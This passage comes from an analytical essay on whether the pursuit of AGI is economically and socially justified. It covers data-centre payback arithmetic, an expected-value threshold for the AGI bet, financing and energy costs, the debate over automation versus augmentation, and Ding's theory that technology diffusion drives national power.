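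| 40% left after costs | $481 billion |
| 65% of spending lasts six years, the rest twenty | $232 billion |

The last row is modelled on Google, which spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment. Google expects this equipment to last six years and its data centres to last between seven and forty. The six-year figure is an accounting assumption, though, and if new chips are so much more efficient that nobody wants to rent four-year-old ones, the true figure is closer to the one in the three-year row.

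The table also covers only one year's purchases. If the four companies spend another trillion dollars in 2027, they would need a further $440 billion of revenue a year, and by 2028 the two years' equipment would have to bring in about $760 billion. But some of the money has nothing to do with AI. About $28 billion of Amazon's $79 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter was outside its cloud business.

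Anthropic and OpenAI together took in $27 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that rate. Their revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts everything that cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026). Adding cloud providers' revenue to the total would count some money twice. When a hospital pays Anthropic a dollar and Anthropic pays Google 48 cents of it for computing, the two companies report $1.48 in revenue, but only one dollar has come from outside the industry.

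The $108 billion leaves out a lot of the new data centres' income, though, because they are also used to run ordinary websites, choose advertisements and serve hundreds of smaller AI firms. Both laboratories' sales also grew by nearly half in a single quarter. At that rate, they would pass $321 billion a year within about nine months. They probably won't grow that fast, since Anthropic's growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even so, the gap between what the equipment must earn and what customers pay is now small enough that it could be closed without AGI.

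### The bet on AGI

Suppose ordinary products turn out to earn back only part of the money. The investment could still be sensible if the prize were large enough. Let p be the probability that the spending leads to AGI, V the value today of the income AGI would bring to the investors who paid for it, and s the share of the cost that they recover if it doesn't. The investors come out ahead on average if:

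p × V + (1 − p) × s × C > C

Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which the bet pays:

p > (1 − s) × C / (V − s × C)

With C at $730 billion, V at $3,000 billion and s at 0.6, investors lose 40% of their money, or $292 billion, if AGI doesn't arrive, and gain $2,270 billion if it does. Investors come out ahead on average when p is above about 11%. These numbers are illustrative too, and nobody knows V to within a factor of ten. V is also much smaller than the value of AGI to society, because it includes only what investors keep.

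Ordinary demand for AI determines s, the share of the cost recovered from ordinary products. Under the assumptions that gave the $321 billion figure, recovering 60% of the cost (s = 0.6) requires earning about $193 billion a year from those products, and each additional $32 billion a year raises s by 0.1.

| Ordinary revenue per year | Share of cost recovered (s) | Lowest probability of AGI at which the bet pays |
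|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24% |
| $96 billion | 0.3 | 18% |
| $193 billion | 0.6 | 11% |
| $289 billion | 0.9 | 3% |
| $321 billion | 1 | 0% |

In the bottom row, investors would be right to build the data centres even if they were certain that AGI was impossible, so critics who call the spending a gamble on AGI would be mistaken. In the top row, those critics would be right, and investors would need to think AGI fairly likely to justify the spending. Strong sales of coding tools therefore weaken the case that the AGI goal wastes capital, although they aren't evidence about whether AGI is near.

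The probability p is easy to overestimate. The chips bought in 2026 will be obsolete by the early 2030s, so p should be the chance that this spending produces AGI for the people who paid for it. Someone could be 90% sure of AGI by 2047 and still put p below 11%, because a system built in 2040 will run on chips that other people bought. The laboratories' knowledge from today's models will outlast the hardware, but rivals will learn much of it too.

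Companies will also place the bet more than once. If AGI takes five years of spending at the 2026 rate, C is $3,650 billion, which is more than V in the example, so the bet loses money even if it succeeds. To keep the threshold at 11%, V would have to be five times as large, about $15 trillion. A company can reconsider each year and stop if progress is poor, but it may already have given up much of that freedom by signing non-cancellable contracts, as Anthropic has.

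The formula understates the case for investing because it assumes a company loses nothing by staying out. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and a rival with much better AI could take that business. Anthropic, if Mowshowitz reads it correctly, thinks it will lose to competitors unless it automates research. Such companies might rationally accept odds that an outside investor would refuse, because their alternative is decline. But if every company spends heavily because it fears the others, they may all end up poorer without being any safer from each other.

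### Will customers keep the gains?

Both calculations assume that AI companies can charge enough to keep a good share of what their products are worth. Competition may prevent that, even if AGI does everything its supporters hope for. If an AI system costs $2 an hour to run and does work for which firms now pay $50, a company with the only such system could charge $40. If three rivals had equally good systems, each would have a reason to undercut the others, and the price would fall towards $2 plus a normal return on the chips. The firms buying the work would save almost $48 an hour, and the AI companies' investors would get very little of that.

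Competition makes the spending harder to earn back in both calculations. If falling prices cut the share of revenue left after running costs from 60% to 30%, earning back the 2026 spending would take $642 billion of revenue a year instead of $321 billion. If competition halved V to $1,500 billion, the threshold for the bet would rise from 11% to about 27%.

Defenders of the spending can reply that revenue has grown rapidly even though prices have been falling for some time. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, but it still rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI cut prices deeply in the summer, and its revenue then grew by almost 50% in a quarter. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes this growth to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products.

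This is good evidence that people want AI at current prices. It is weaker evidence about profit, because OpenAI still spends more than two dollars for each dollar it earns, so its investors are in effect subsidizing its customers. The growth also took place during a shortage. Anthropic probably would not have paid a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term capacity if cheaper computers had been available. A shortage protects prices because rivals that can't get chips can't take many customers. The four cloud companies are now spending $730 billion to relieve it. If margins hold up through 2028, when much of the new capacity should be running, the competition argument will look much weaker.

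Falling prices hurt the laboratories before they hurt the cloud companies, which charge for the use of their computers whether or not their customers make a profit. This protects the cloud companies only as long as their customers can pay. If a cloud company's largest customer goes bankrupt, the company has to find another use for its data centres, probably at a lower price.

### Borrowed money

The public has a stake in whether spending on AI is earned back, because losses could spread beyond shareholders. Companies that spend more cash than they take in have to draw on savings or borrow, and lenders who aren't repaid may cut back on lending to everyone else. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned about the risk that debt-financed spending on AI poses to the financial system.

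Some AI financing is circular, meaning that money a company invests returns to it as revenue. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which uses the money to rent the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports the rent as revenue and borrows against it to build another data centre. If the laboratory then loses its customers and can't pay the rent, the cloud company loses at once the value of its investment and its biggest tenant, whose rent it needed to repay the loan. Its lenders may be pension funds and insurers that did not choose to invest in AI.

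A Meta deal shows how hard AI financing can be to follow. Fitzgerald describes data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta will put in 20%, other investors will provide the rest, and Meta will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Most of the cost therefore won't appear in Meta's capital expenditure, although Meta will make lease payments for years. Fitzgerald, who follows these accounts closely, isn't sure how even the 20% will appear in them.

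The Bank's warning would apply to any boom of this size that depended on debt and optimistic forecasts, whether or not anyone believed in AGI. In the late 1990s, telephone companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow faster than it did. Many went bankrupt, and their lenders lost large sums on an ordinary technology.

One way to estimate how much of the risk comes from the AGI goal is to ask what each company would cancel if it learned that AGI was impossible. Judging by Jassy's account, Amazon would choose to cancel little, because he expects ordinary customers to fill the new capacity, though it might lose some orders from laboratories. OpenAI would find its spending harder to justify, because its current products don't come close to covering it, although young companies often lose money for years while they win customers. Anthropic's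 current business would survive, but the company would struggle to justify its longest contracts or a plan built around automated research. The AGI goal's share of the risk is therefore probably largest for the laboratories and those who lend against their promises, and smaller for holders of the cloud companies' bonds.

### Phones, power and carbon

People who never use AI are already paying for the build-out when they buy a phone. AI servers need large amounts of memory, which comes from the same factories that supply phone and computer makers. When AI companies buy up memory, phone makers pay more for what is left. The market researcher IDC expects the shortage to make phones more expensive.

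Cheap phones are affected most, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost and their makers have little profit to absorb the increase. Part of a rise in the average price can also come from the cheapest models disappearing, which raises the average even if every remaining model costs the same as before. People who could afford only a $150 phone are still worse off when this happens.

In a shortage, the last few buyers have a disproportionate effect on the price, so the AGI goal can raise memory prices substantially even if it accounts for little of the demand. Suppose factories can make 100 units of memory a year and buyers want 110 at the old price. If the hope of AGI accounts for 10 of those units, less than a tenth of demand, there would be no shortage without it. Companies investing the same amount in AI for ordinary purposes would have bought the same memory, so the effect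 of the goal depends on how much it increases or speeds up investment. New memory factories take years to build, so the same orders spread over ten years would have done far less damage.

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that all data centres together used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and projected that their use would more than double by 2030. Their share can be much larger in some regions. In the United States, the independent monitor of PJM, a power grid that serves all or part of thirteen states, attributed $9.3 billion of one year's payments for generating capacity to data centres. Households pay part of these costs through their bills. The monitor's figure included demand from data centres that companies had announced but not yet built, so overconfident plans can raise bills even if the companies later abandon them.

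None of the sums above include the damage from greenhouse gases. A data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year. If all of that comes from gas power stations, which emit about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it causes 3.5 million tonnes of emissions. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne at about $190, or roughly $670 million a year for this data centre. A gigawatt of AI capacity cost something like $50 billion in 2025, and by the payback formula it would need revenue of about $22 billion a year. Charging the owner for the climate damage would therefore raise the revenue it needs by about 3% if nothing else changed, or about 5% if the charge reduced the share left after running costs. Such a charge would probably affect the choice of power source more than the decision to build.

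The goal of building AGI can affect whether people tolerate a data centre's emissions, though the emissions don't depend on why a company built it. Eric Schmidt has argued that AI has a better chance than people of solving climate change, which would be a difficult argument to make for a data centre that ran payroll software.

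## Does aiming at human-like ability produce less useful technology?

Several economists think that people who set out to match human ability tend to build replacements for workers, and neglect machines that would be worth more because they do what nobody can do unaided. They consider this difference very important, but it doesn't show up in a payback calculation, where a dollar of AI revenue counts the same whether a customer paid to replace a bookkeeper or to help her catch fraud. Another criticism is that general systems take money and talent away from specialised ones.

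### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if its answers could be mistaken for a person's. Many AI researchers have been trying to match human abilities ever since. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that too much of this effort could leave most people poorer and less powerful.

Automation replaces a worker with a machine, while augmentation uses a machine to make a worker more productive. A translator whose employer can get equally good translations from a machine has little hope of a pay rise. A bulldozer driver is in a better position, because the bulldozer is useless without a driver and lets them move far more earth than someone with a shovel. Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation has mattered far more than automation for most of the past two centuries, during which the median wage has grown more than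 tenfold.

The trap is political. If machines did all the work, a government could tax their owners and share out the money. But everyone else would depend on the owners' consent, because workers who aren't needed gain nothing by striking, and concentrated wealth tends to bring political power. A company also loses an experienced nurse's knowledge when she quits, but it can own and copy that knowledge once it is in a machine.

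Brynjolfsson also thinks that imitating people creates less value. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job of their day, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick, they would have had plenty of leisure but no antibiotics or telephones. Most of the value economies have created since then has come from new goods and services rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

This second argument is weaker against AGI than against the human-like AI Brynjolfsson had in mind. The imaginary Greek machines invent nothing, whereas AI companies want AGI largely because it could do research. If the Greeks had also automated invention, they might have developed antibiotics early. Brynjolfsson avoids the term AGI because a system that could solve every problem that any person, animal or machine can solve would not be human-like. But his point about bargaining power gets stronger as machines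 improve, because employers would need people even less if machines could also invent. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most valuable work, which is the kind of substitute he fears.

Much of the pressure to automate would exist even if nobody were pursuing AGI. Managers like automation because wages are usually their largest cost, and because putting a machine into an existing task is easier than redesigning the business. American tax law also favours it. In 2021 the top federal tax rate was 37% on wages but only 20% on long-term capital gains. The goal of AGI has more influence on researchers, who like to copy human abilities partly because people prove that those abilities are possible.

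In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) put more blame on the goal of AGI. They think an "ideological vision" of AGI as the highest pursuit has become influential in AI research. They also suggest that an organisation that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to invest in a tool for electricians now. Both effects are plausible, but the economists acknowledge that there are no authoritative figures on how much AI development aims at automation, and they rely on anecdotes.

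### Automation that gains little

Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it can also raise demand for their labor. When a machine makes something cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and firms need people for the tasks that machines still can't do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, point out that this benefit is proportional to the cost saving. They therefore worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which are only just good enough to replace workers.

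In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) describe self-checkout as an example of automation that replaces workers but brings little benefit. Shops employ fewer cashiers, but customers now do the scanning, so groceries hardly get cheaper and few new jobs appear elsewhere.

New kinds of work can make up for the jobs that automation removes. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced demand for American labour by 0.48% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017 automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. They infer these figures from changes in each industry's labour share, the part of its income that goes to workers, so the figures may include the effects of other changes. The estimates also predate today's language models.

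The think tank ITIF replies in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) that higher living standards come largely from technology that saves labour. History supports this, since people who left farming as machines took over went on to produce many other things. But ITIF's argument doesn't really answer the complaint about self-checkout, where the saving is small. AGI would hardly be a so-so technology if it could do a lawyer's work for a few dollars an hour. The complaint applies much better to the half-reliable agents that companies may sell on the way to AGI. Acemoglu assumes only modest savings in his low estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

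### Two tools with the same saving

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine several AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One, the Automator, is meant to make trained mechanics unnecessary, while another, the Assistant, helps them solve harder problems. Two tools like these can look identical in an airline's accounts under some hypothetical numbers.

Suppose an airline employs 100 mechanics at $80,000 a year each to do 10,000 repairs. The Automator takes over routine inspections, so the airline needs only 60 mechanics for the same repairs. The Assistant helps all 100 find faults sooner, so planes return to service faster and the airline rents fewer replacements.

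| Per year | Automator | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics employed | 60 | 100 |
| Saving on mechanics' pay | $3.2 million | None |
| Saving on hired planes | None | $3.2 million |
| Cost of the tool | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Airline's net saving | $2 million | $2 million |

The airline's choice of tool would strongly affect the mechanics' jobs and pay. The Automator costs $30,000 for each mechanic it replaces, so the airline would have no reason to pay anyone more than that for routine inspections. The 40 mechanics who lost their jobs would also compete with the 60 who kept theirs, pushing wages down further. With the Assistant, each mechanic would save the airline $32,000 a year on hired planes, and rival airlines would want mechanics who can use it. If the mechanics won a quarter of the net saving, each would earn $5,000 more.

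The tools can also affect the country's output differently. With the Automator, the airline does the same number of repairs, so the country gains only if the 40 mechanics produce something elsewhere. If each produces $80,000 a year in a new job, they add $3.2 million of output, or $2 million after subtracting the resources the tool uses. If each produces $50,000, the net gain is $0.8 million. If they find no work, the country is $1.2 million worse off, even though the airline is $2 million better off. The Assistant frees planes instead of people. If other airlines can use the planes, the country gains the full $2 million, and no mechanics need to retrain for other jobs.

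The Automator does better on average productivity, raising repairs per mechanic from 100 to 167, while the Assistant leaves the figure unchanged. But the Automator also makes an extra mechanic less valuable. Acemoglu and Johnson stress that employers hire according to marginal productivity, which is what one more worker would add, rather than average output per worker.

Real tools are harder to classify. The Assistant might let beginners do work only veterans could do before, which would hold down the veterans' pay. Ride-hailing apps did something similar by making a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets unnecessary. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 170% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the national average. Established drivers were worse off, but many newcomers gained work they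 evidently preferred to their alternatives.

The economist Joshua Gans complains that he still doesn't know what "pro-worker AI" is after reading the paper that sets out to define it. Ride-hailing shows why his complaint is reasonable. A laboratory that promised to build only tools that help workers would often struggle to decide which tools qualified.

### What a specialised tool can do

Donovan (2025) argues in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months* that the drive for superintelligence has brought huge investment in chatbots at the expense of specialised tools that already help in fields from science to photography. Donovan, a former White House science official who supports fusion energy, sees a familiar pattern in which promises of quick success draw money away from difficult engineering.

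A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening shows how much a specialised tool can achieve. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other group, an AI program helped decide whether a mammogram needed one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. The program was Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

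Screening with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026). The false alarm rate was the same in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but chance could easily explain that difference. An earlier analysis found that AI reduced radiologists' screen-reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

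For every 100 cancers, screening with the program caught about seven more than screening without it, and it took less of the radiologists' time. The program both automates and augments their work, since it removes some of their reading and makes the rest more accurate. Brynjolfsson had used reading mammograms as an example of how little of a job narrow AI can take over, because radiologists have 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient.

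The researchers compared Transpara with no AI at all, so the trial doesn't show that narrow tools beat general ones. They also enrolled their last patients in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The trial also doesn't show that AGI companies are depriving specialised projects of money. To show that, Donovan would need to identify useful tools that nobody built because the engineers or investors had gone to AGI companies instead. There are probably some, because engineers who work full-time on AGI can't also work full-time on specialised tools. But without AGI companies, many of the investors might have bought property or shares in oil companies rather than funding better cancer screening.

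### General models doing specialised work

The best defence of general systems is that a single model can now do many jobs that once seemed to need specialised ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics. A year later it reached gold with a version of its general Gemini model. In November 2026 a mathematician used Claude, a general model that people also use to write emails, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean's maintainers then confirmed.

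Engineers have also used general models for very large programming jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt one of its systems in more than 800,000 lines of code. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), one engineer did most of that work in about three and a half months, with a team's support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

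Language models can control robots, though not yet very well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial in which a humanoid running the company's specialised robot models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The tasks differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but few factories could use a robot that failed four times in ten.

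Brynjolfsson acknowledges that generality has a practical advantage, because narrow systems often fail when something unexpected happens. A program trained on mammograms can't help diagnose a broken wrist. Money spent on general ability can also contribute to specialised tools such as Gemini Robotics, which belongs to the same family as Google's general models.

Specialised systems seem to keep their lead where the job is narrow and often repeated, and mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital can test a mammogram program on mammograms, but a general model is harder to test because its makers may not have decided what it is for, a problem called "generality debt". General models also still make mistakes with images that people find easy. They sometimes do best when they use a narrow program, such as the proof checker Lean. The two kinds of system therefore often work together, although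 they still compete for chips and engineers.

### What the labour market shows

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of the output of American nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Output per hour rose 2.4% from a year earlier, while hourly pay and benefits rose only 0.7% after inflation. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) measures pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. By that broader measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

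Brynjolfsson's argument predicts a falling labour share, but most of the fall came before today's AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the nonfarm series, which peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been 54–57% since 2010. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told clients that the productivity gains behind the growing gap between profits and pay largely predate the AI boom (Fortune, 2026). AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but the national figures can't separate its effect from those of other causes.

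Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records to follow millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But in the occupations AI affects most, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less affected jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

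That pattern could have other causes, since nobody assigned AI to occupations at random. Interest rates rose sharply at about the time ChatGPT appeared and might have stopped firms from hiring beginners. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen conclude that interest rates don't explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring well. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), discussing an earlier version of the payroll study, notes that entry-level employment fell where people mostly used AI to automate work, but not where they used it to learn or become more productive. This supports Brynjolfsson's distinction between automation and augmentation fairly well.

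The payroll study is much weaker evidence about the effect of the AGI goal, because it concerns how employers use AI rather than what its developers aim for. A bank that replaces its call centre with a chatbot would probably do so whether or not the chatbot's maker believed in AGI. Isolating the goal's effect would require comparing jobs in places that use tools from AGI companies with jobs in places that use equally capable tools from companies not pursuing AGI. That comparison would be hard, because the most capable general models come largely from companies pursuing AGI.

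Programming is the most likely exception. It is among the jobs where prospects for young workers have worsened, and AI companies have their own reason to automate it, because they hope AI will build better AI. But coding tools are also among the products customers most want, so a company with no interest in AGI would probably have built them too.

### Aiming at AGI and assisting people

A company can pursue AGI and still build tools that assist people, because the same model can serve both purposes. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, used a large language model to build an assistant that helps electricians and engineers diagnose faulty machinery. Acemoglu and colleagues report that it halved the average time engineers took to complete maintenance reports, and that engineers can correct its recommendations. They describe pro-worker AI as a different vision of how to use technology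 rather than a different technology. They also guess that an app that coaches cleaners is technically similar to one that Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers.

The goal can still affect what a laboratory improves first. A laboratory that judges a model by how much it can do alone will work on autonomy, while one that judges it by how much better people work with it, as METR did in its test of AI-assisted research, may put more effort into explanations that a person can check. A laboratory can use both measures, but OpenAI's definition of AGI covers only what a system can do alone.

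The two aims become harder to combine as models improve. Acemoglu and colleagues think AI is a better assistant than replacement partly because it makes mistakes. A doctor can benefit from an imperfect tool, but few patients would want it to treat them by itself. If AGI companies eliminate the mistakes, one of the main reasons to keep the doctor disappears. A software update could likewise turn the airline's Assistant into the Automator. Whether the airline kept its 100 mechanics would then depend more on wages, taxes and safety rules than on the laboratory's intentions.

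## Does a country fall behind by chasing AGI instead of spreading the AI it has?

Tools like the airline's Automator and Assistant add nothing to a country's output until firms buy them and staff learn to use them. Several scholars of international politics think this adoption will decide which country gains most from AI. They worry that the US government will focus on reaching AGI first and neglect the slower work of getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and that China is already doing this.

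### The case against a sprint

Horowitz and Kahn made this argument in Foreign Affairs in September 2025, in response to a popular theory about why the race matters. According to that theory, an AGI could improve itself in many ways at once and soon surpass anything people can do. Whoever built it first would gain the profits, the scientific discoveries and the military power, and could then keep everyone else from catching up, so the race would be short and second place would be worth nothing.

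Horowitz and Kahn object that the race to AGI has no clear endpoint. They consider any policy built around reaching AGI "inherently dubious" because researchers can't agree on what it is. Two months earlier, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had criticized comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the Moon landing, which had clear endpoints. This objection is weak on its own, because a government could drop the word AGI, list the abilities it wants and race for those.

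The argument depends much more on their claim that countries gain from AI by using it. Besides electricity, they cite the internal combustion engine. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built his in 1876, and others improved it for decades before cars became common. The most prominent early winner was Ford, an American company that led because of its manufacturing methods rather than its engines. German carmakers also did very well, but Germany never had a monopoly. The example shows that inventing something first doesn't guarantee the largest share of the gains. It can't show that AGI would follow the same pattern, and people who expect AGI to improve itself will object that engines couldn't do that.

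Horowitz and Kahn want the US government to go first in adopting AI. They propose training public employees of all kinds to use it and to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. They want agencies to modernise their computers and connect data now scattered across offices, which they expect to take billions of dollars of procurement, especially at the Pentagon. They also want the government to expand the National AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power and data for researchers who can't afford what the big companies have. Many of the uses they envision are mundane, such as predicting when a vehicle will need repair or handling purchasing paperwork.

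Horowitz and Kahn argue that adoption needs help, partly because AI projects often fail. By some estimates, more than 80% of AI projects fail to deliver results, and industry surveys suggest that 88% of pilots never reach full use. They attribute many of these failures to poor integration or to tools that didn't fit the problem. They think private firms would be less nervous about trying AI if a government got it working in its own large bureaucracies.

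They concede that some of the best policies for adoption would also bring AGI closer. New power stations can supply a hospital's AI tools or a laboratory's training runs, and publicly funded research improves algorithms for everybody. Because chips, electricity and basic research serve both strategies, the two compete over less than the argument suggests. But teaching tax officials to use a chatbot does almost nothing for AGI, and a veterans' hospital gains nothing from an enormous training run until someone builds a product from it.

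Jan Krikke restated the critique in Asia Times in 2026 and warned that if companies keep promising AGI and it doesn't come, disappointed investors could abandon useful AI along with the speculative kind, as they did in earlier "AI winters". The pursuit of AGI would then have hurt adoption. This is less likely now than in the 1980s, because AI companies have tens of billions of dollars in revenue from customers who want existing products.

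### How earlier technologies shifted power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, develops the underlying theory most fully in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He divides technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (its first practical use) and diffusion (its spread). In an interview with The Wire China, he said that innovation might matter most for a new drug, but that for a general-purpose technology the most important factor is always how well a country can spread it.

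His reason is that a general-purpose technology pays off fully only when other technologies change to fit it. People first used electricity mainly for lighting, and the larger productivity gains came much later, after factories had electrified. Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and expect limits on speed at each stage.

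Ding argues against "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country gets ahead by dominating a fast-growing new industry, exporting at monopoly prices for a few years, and investing the profits in further growth. He uses three historical cases to argue that the most prominent industries mattered less than a technology that drew less attention but spread through the whole economy.

| Period | Headline industries | What spread widely | Country that pulled ahead |
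|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1840 | Textiles, steam engines | Mechanisation, using cheap iron | Britain |
| 1870–1914 | Chemicals, electricity | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | United States |
| 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics, chip components | Computers | United States |

In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemists and the United States was far from the scientific frontier. But American factories quickly adopted machine tools that cut metal and wood precisely enough to make parts interchangeable. The owner of a broken rifle could buy a new part instead of a new rifle, and the same methods soon produced sewing machines and bicycles. A century later, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake their own. But Japanese businesses adopted computers much more slowly than American ones, and Japan never sustained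 the productivity growth it needed to do so.

Japan is Ding's most useful case, because leading-sector theory predicted a change of leadership that didn't happen. Britain is less useful for choosing between the theories, since it led in textiles and steam as well as in mechanisation. Ding also tested a wider group of countries statistically, comparing their training of software engineers with their use of computers.

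Ding thinks a large supply of ordinary engineers made the difference. During the first industrial revolution, British mechanics learned at night lectures, and in the third, Americans took computer science degrees. His modern example is Yuan Wenkai, a graduate of an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong who became an expert in managing automation at a logistics warehouse. Yuan won't invent a new kind of AI, but a country needs many people like Yuan before AI can change its economy.

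This theory supports Horowitz and Kahn's advice but not their alarm, because Ding thinks the United States is better than China at diffusion. When he sorted international science and technology rankings into measures of innovation and diffusion, China came around the top ten for innovation and closer to the forties for diffusion. It lagged far behind the United States in business use of computers, industrial software and cloud computing, all of which make AI easier to adopt. He also found 159 universities in the United States with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, compared with 29 in China. China does spread some technologies very quickly, including high-speed rail, which the state can pay for, and cheap consumer apps such as mobile payments. But a factory has to earn back what it spends on expensive software, and poorer firms can afford less of it.

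Ding's figures predate the latest models, and a count of conference papers only roughly measures a country's ability to install software in workplaces such as warehouses. Still, anyone who uses his theory to argue that America is losing has to explain why his evidence suggested the opposite.

### Objections to Ding's account

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight. If nobody can recognise a general-purpose technology in advance, telling a government to spread one is of little use. Ding answers that researchers can estimate how general a technology is from how many other fields' patents draw on it. He told The Wire China that AI looks more general than biotechnology or blockchain, both by that measure and by job advertisements.

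Drezner also doubts that politicians will act on a theory whose benefits take decades to appear. Ding cites the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking, as proof that they sometimes do. He adds that leaders can at least use his findings to avoid mistakes, such as shutting out the Chinese students who enlarge America's supply of AI engineers. He is less sympathetic to the general complaint that his theory is hard to use, writing that his job was to find out how technology shifts power and that acting on the findings is up to politicians.

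David Kang argues more simply that Japan failed because it had too few people. To match the American economy, Japan would have needed far higher output per person than the United States, whereas China, with four times America's population, needs only a quarter of American output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large, poor population uses up much of what it produces. By that standard Japan came close. In the early 1990s its total output reached 71% of America's and its output per person about 85%. China's total is now around 65% of America's, and it is further behind on efficiency than Japan was. Ding's reply gives good reason to treat Japan as a serious challenger, but population may still partly explain why Japan failed.

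Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen's review raises the objection that matters most for AGI in a single question. They ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and could spread by replicating itself. In Ding's theory, the supply of skilled people limits how fast a technology spreads. Steam engines couldn't train mechanics, but an AI that could do an engineer's job might install itself in a warehouse with little human help. The country with the best AI would then also have the most engineering labor.

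As of late 2026, that possibility has only partly come true. AI can already do much of the programming that adoption requires, as GitHub found when one engineer and a set of agents rebuilt a large system in a few months. But people still have to decide what the system should do and check the result, and Ding's broad supply of engineers would still matter for that work.

### A sum with two countries

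A country with worse AI could gain more from it by using it more widely. Suppose country A's models raise output by 20% wherever firms use them, but firms use them in only 10% of the economy. Country B's models raise output by only 15%, but firms use them in 30% of the economy. Total output then rises by 2% in A (20% of 10%) and by 4.5% in B (15% of 30%).

If A's use of AI doesn't spread any further, A catches up only when the gain from its models reaches 45%, more than double what it was. A could also catch up by spreading its current models to 22.5% of the economy.

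| Country A | Gain where firms use AI | Share of economy using it | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Much better models, same spread | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Same models, wider spread | 20% | 22.5% | 4.5% |
| Somewhat better models that also spread | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| AGI that doubles output where firms use it | 100% | 10% | 10% |

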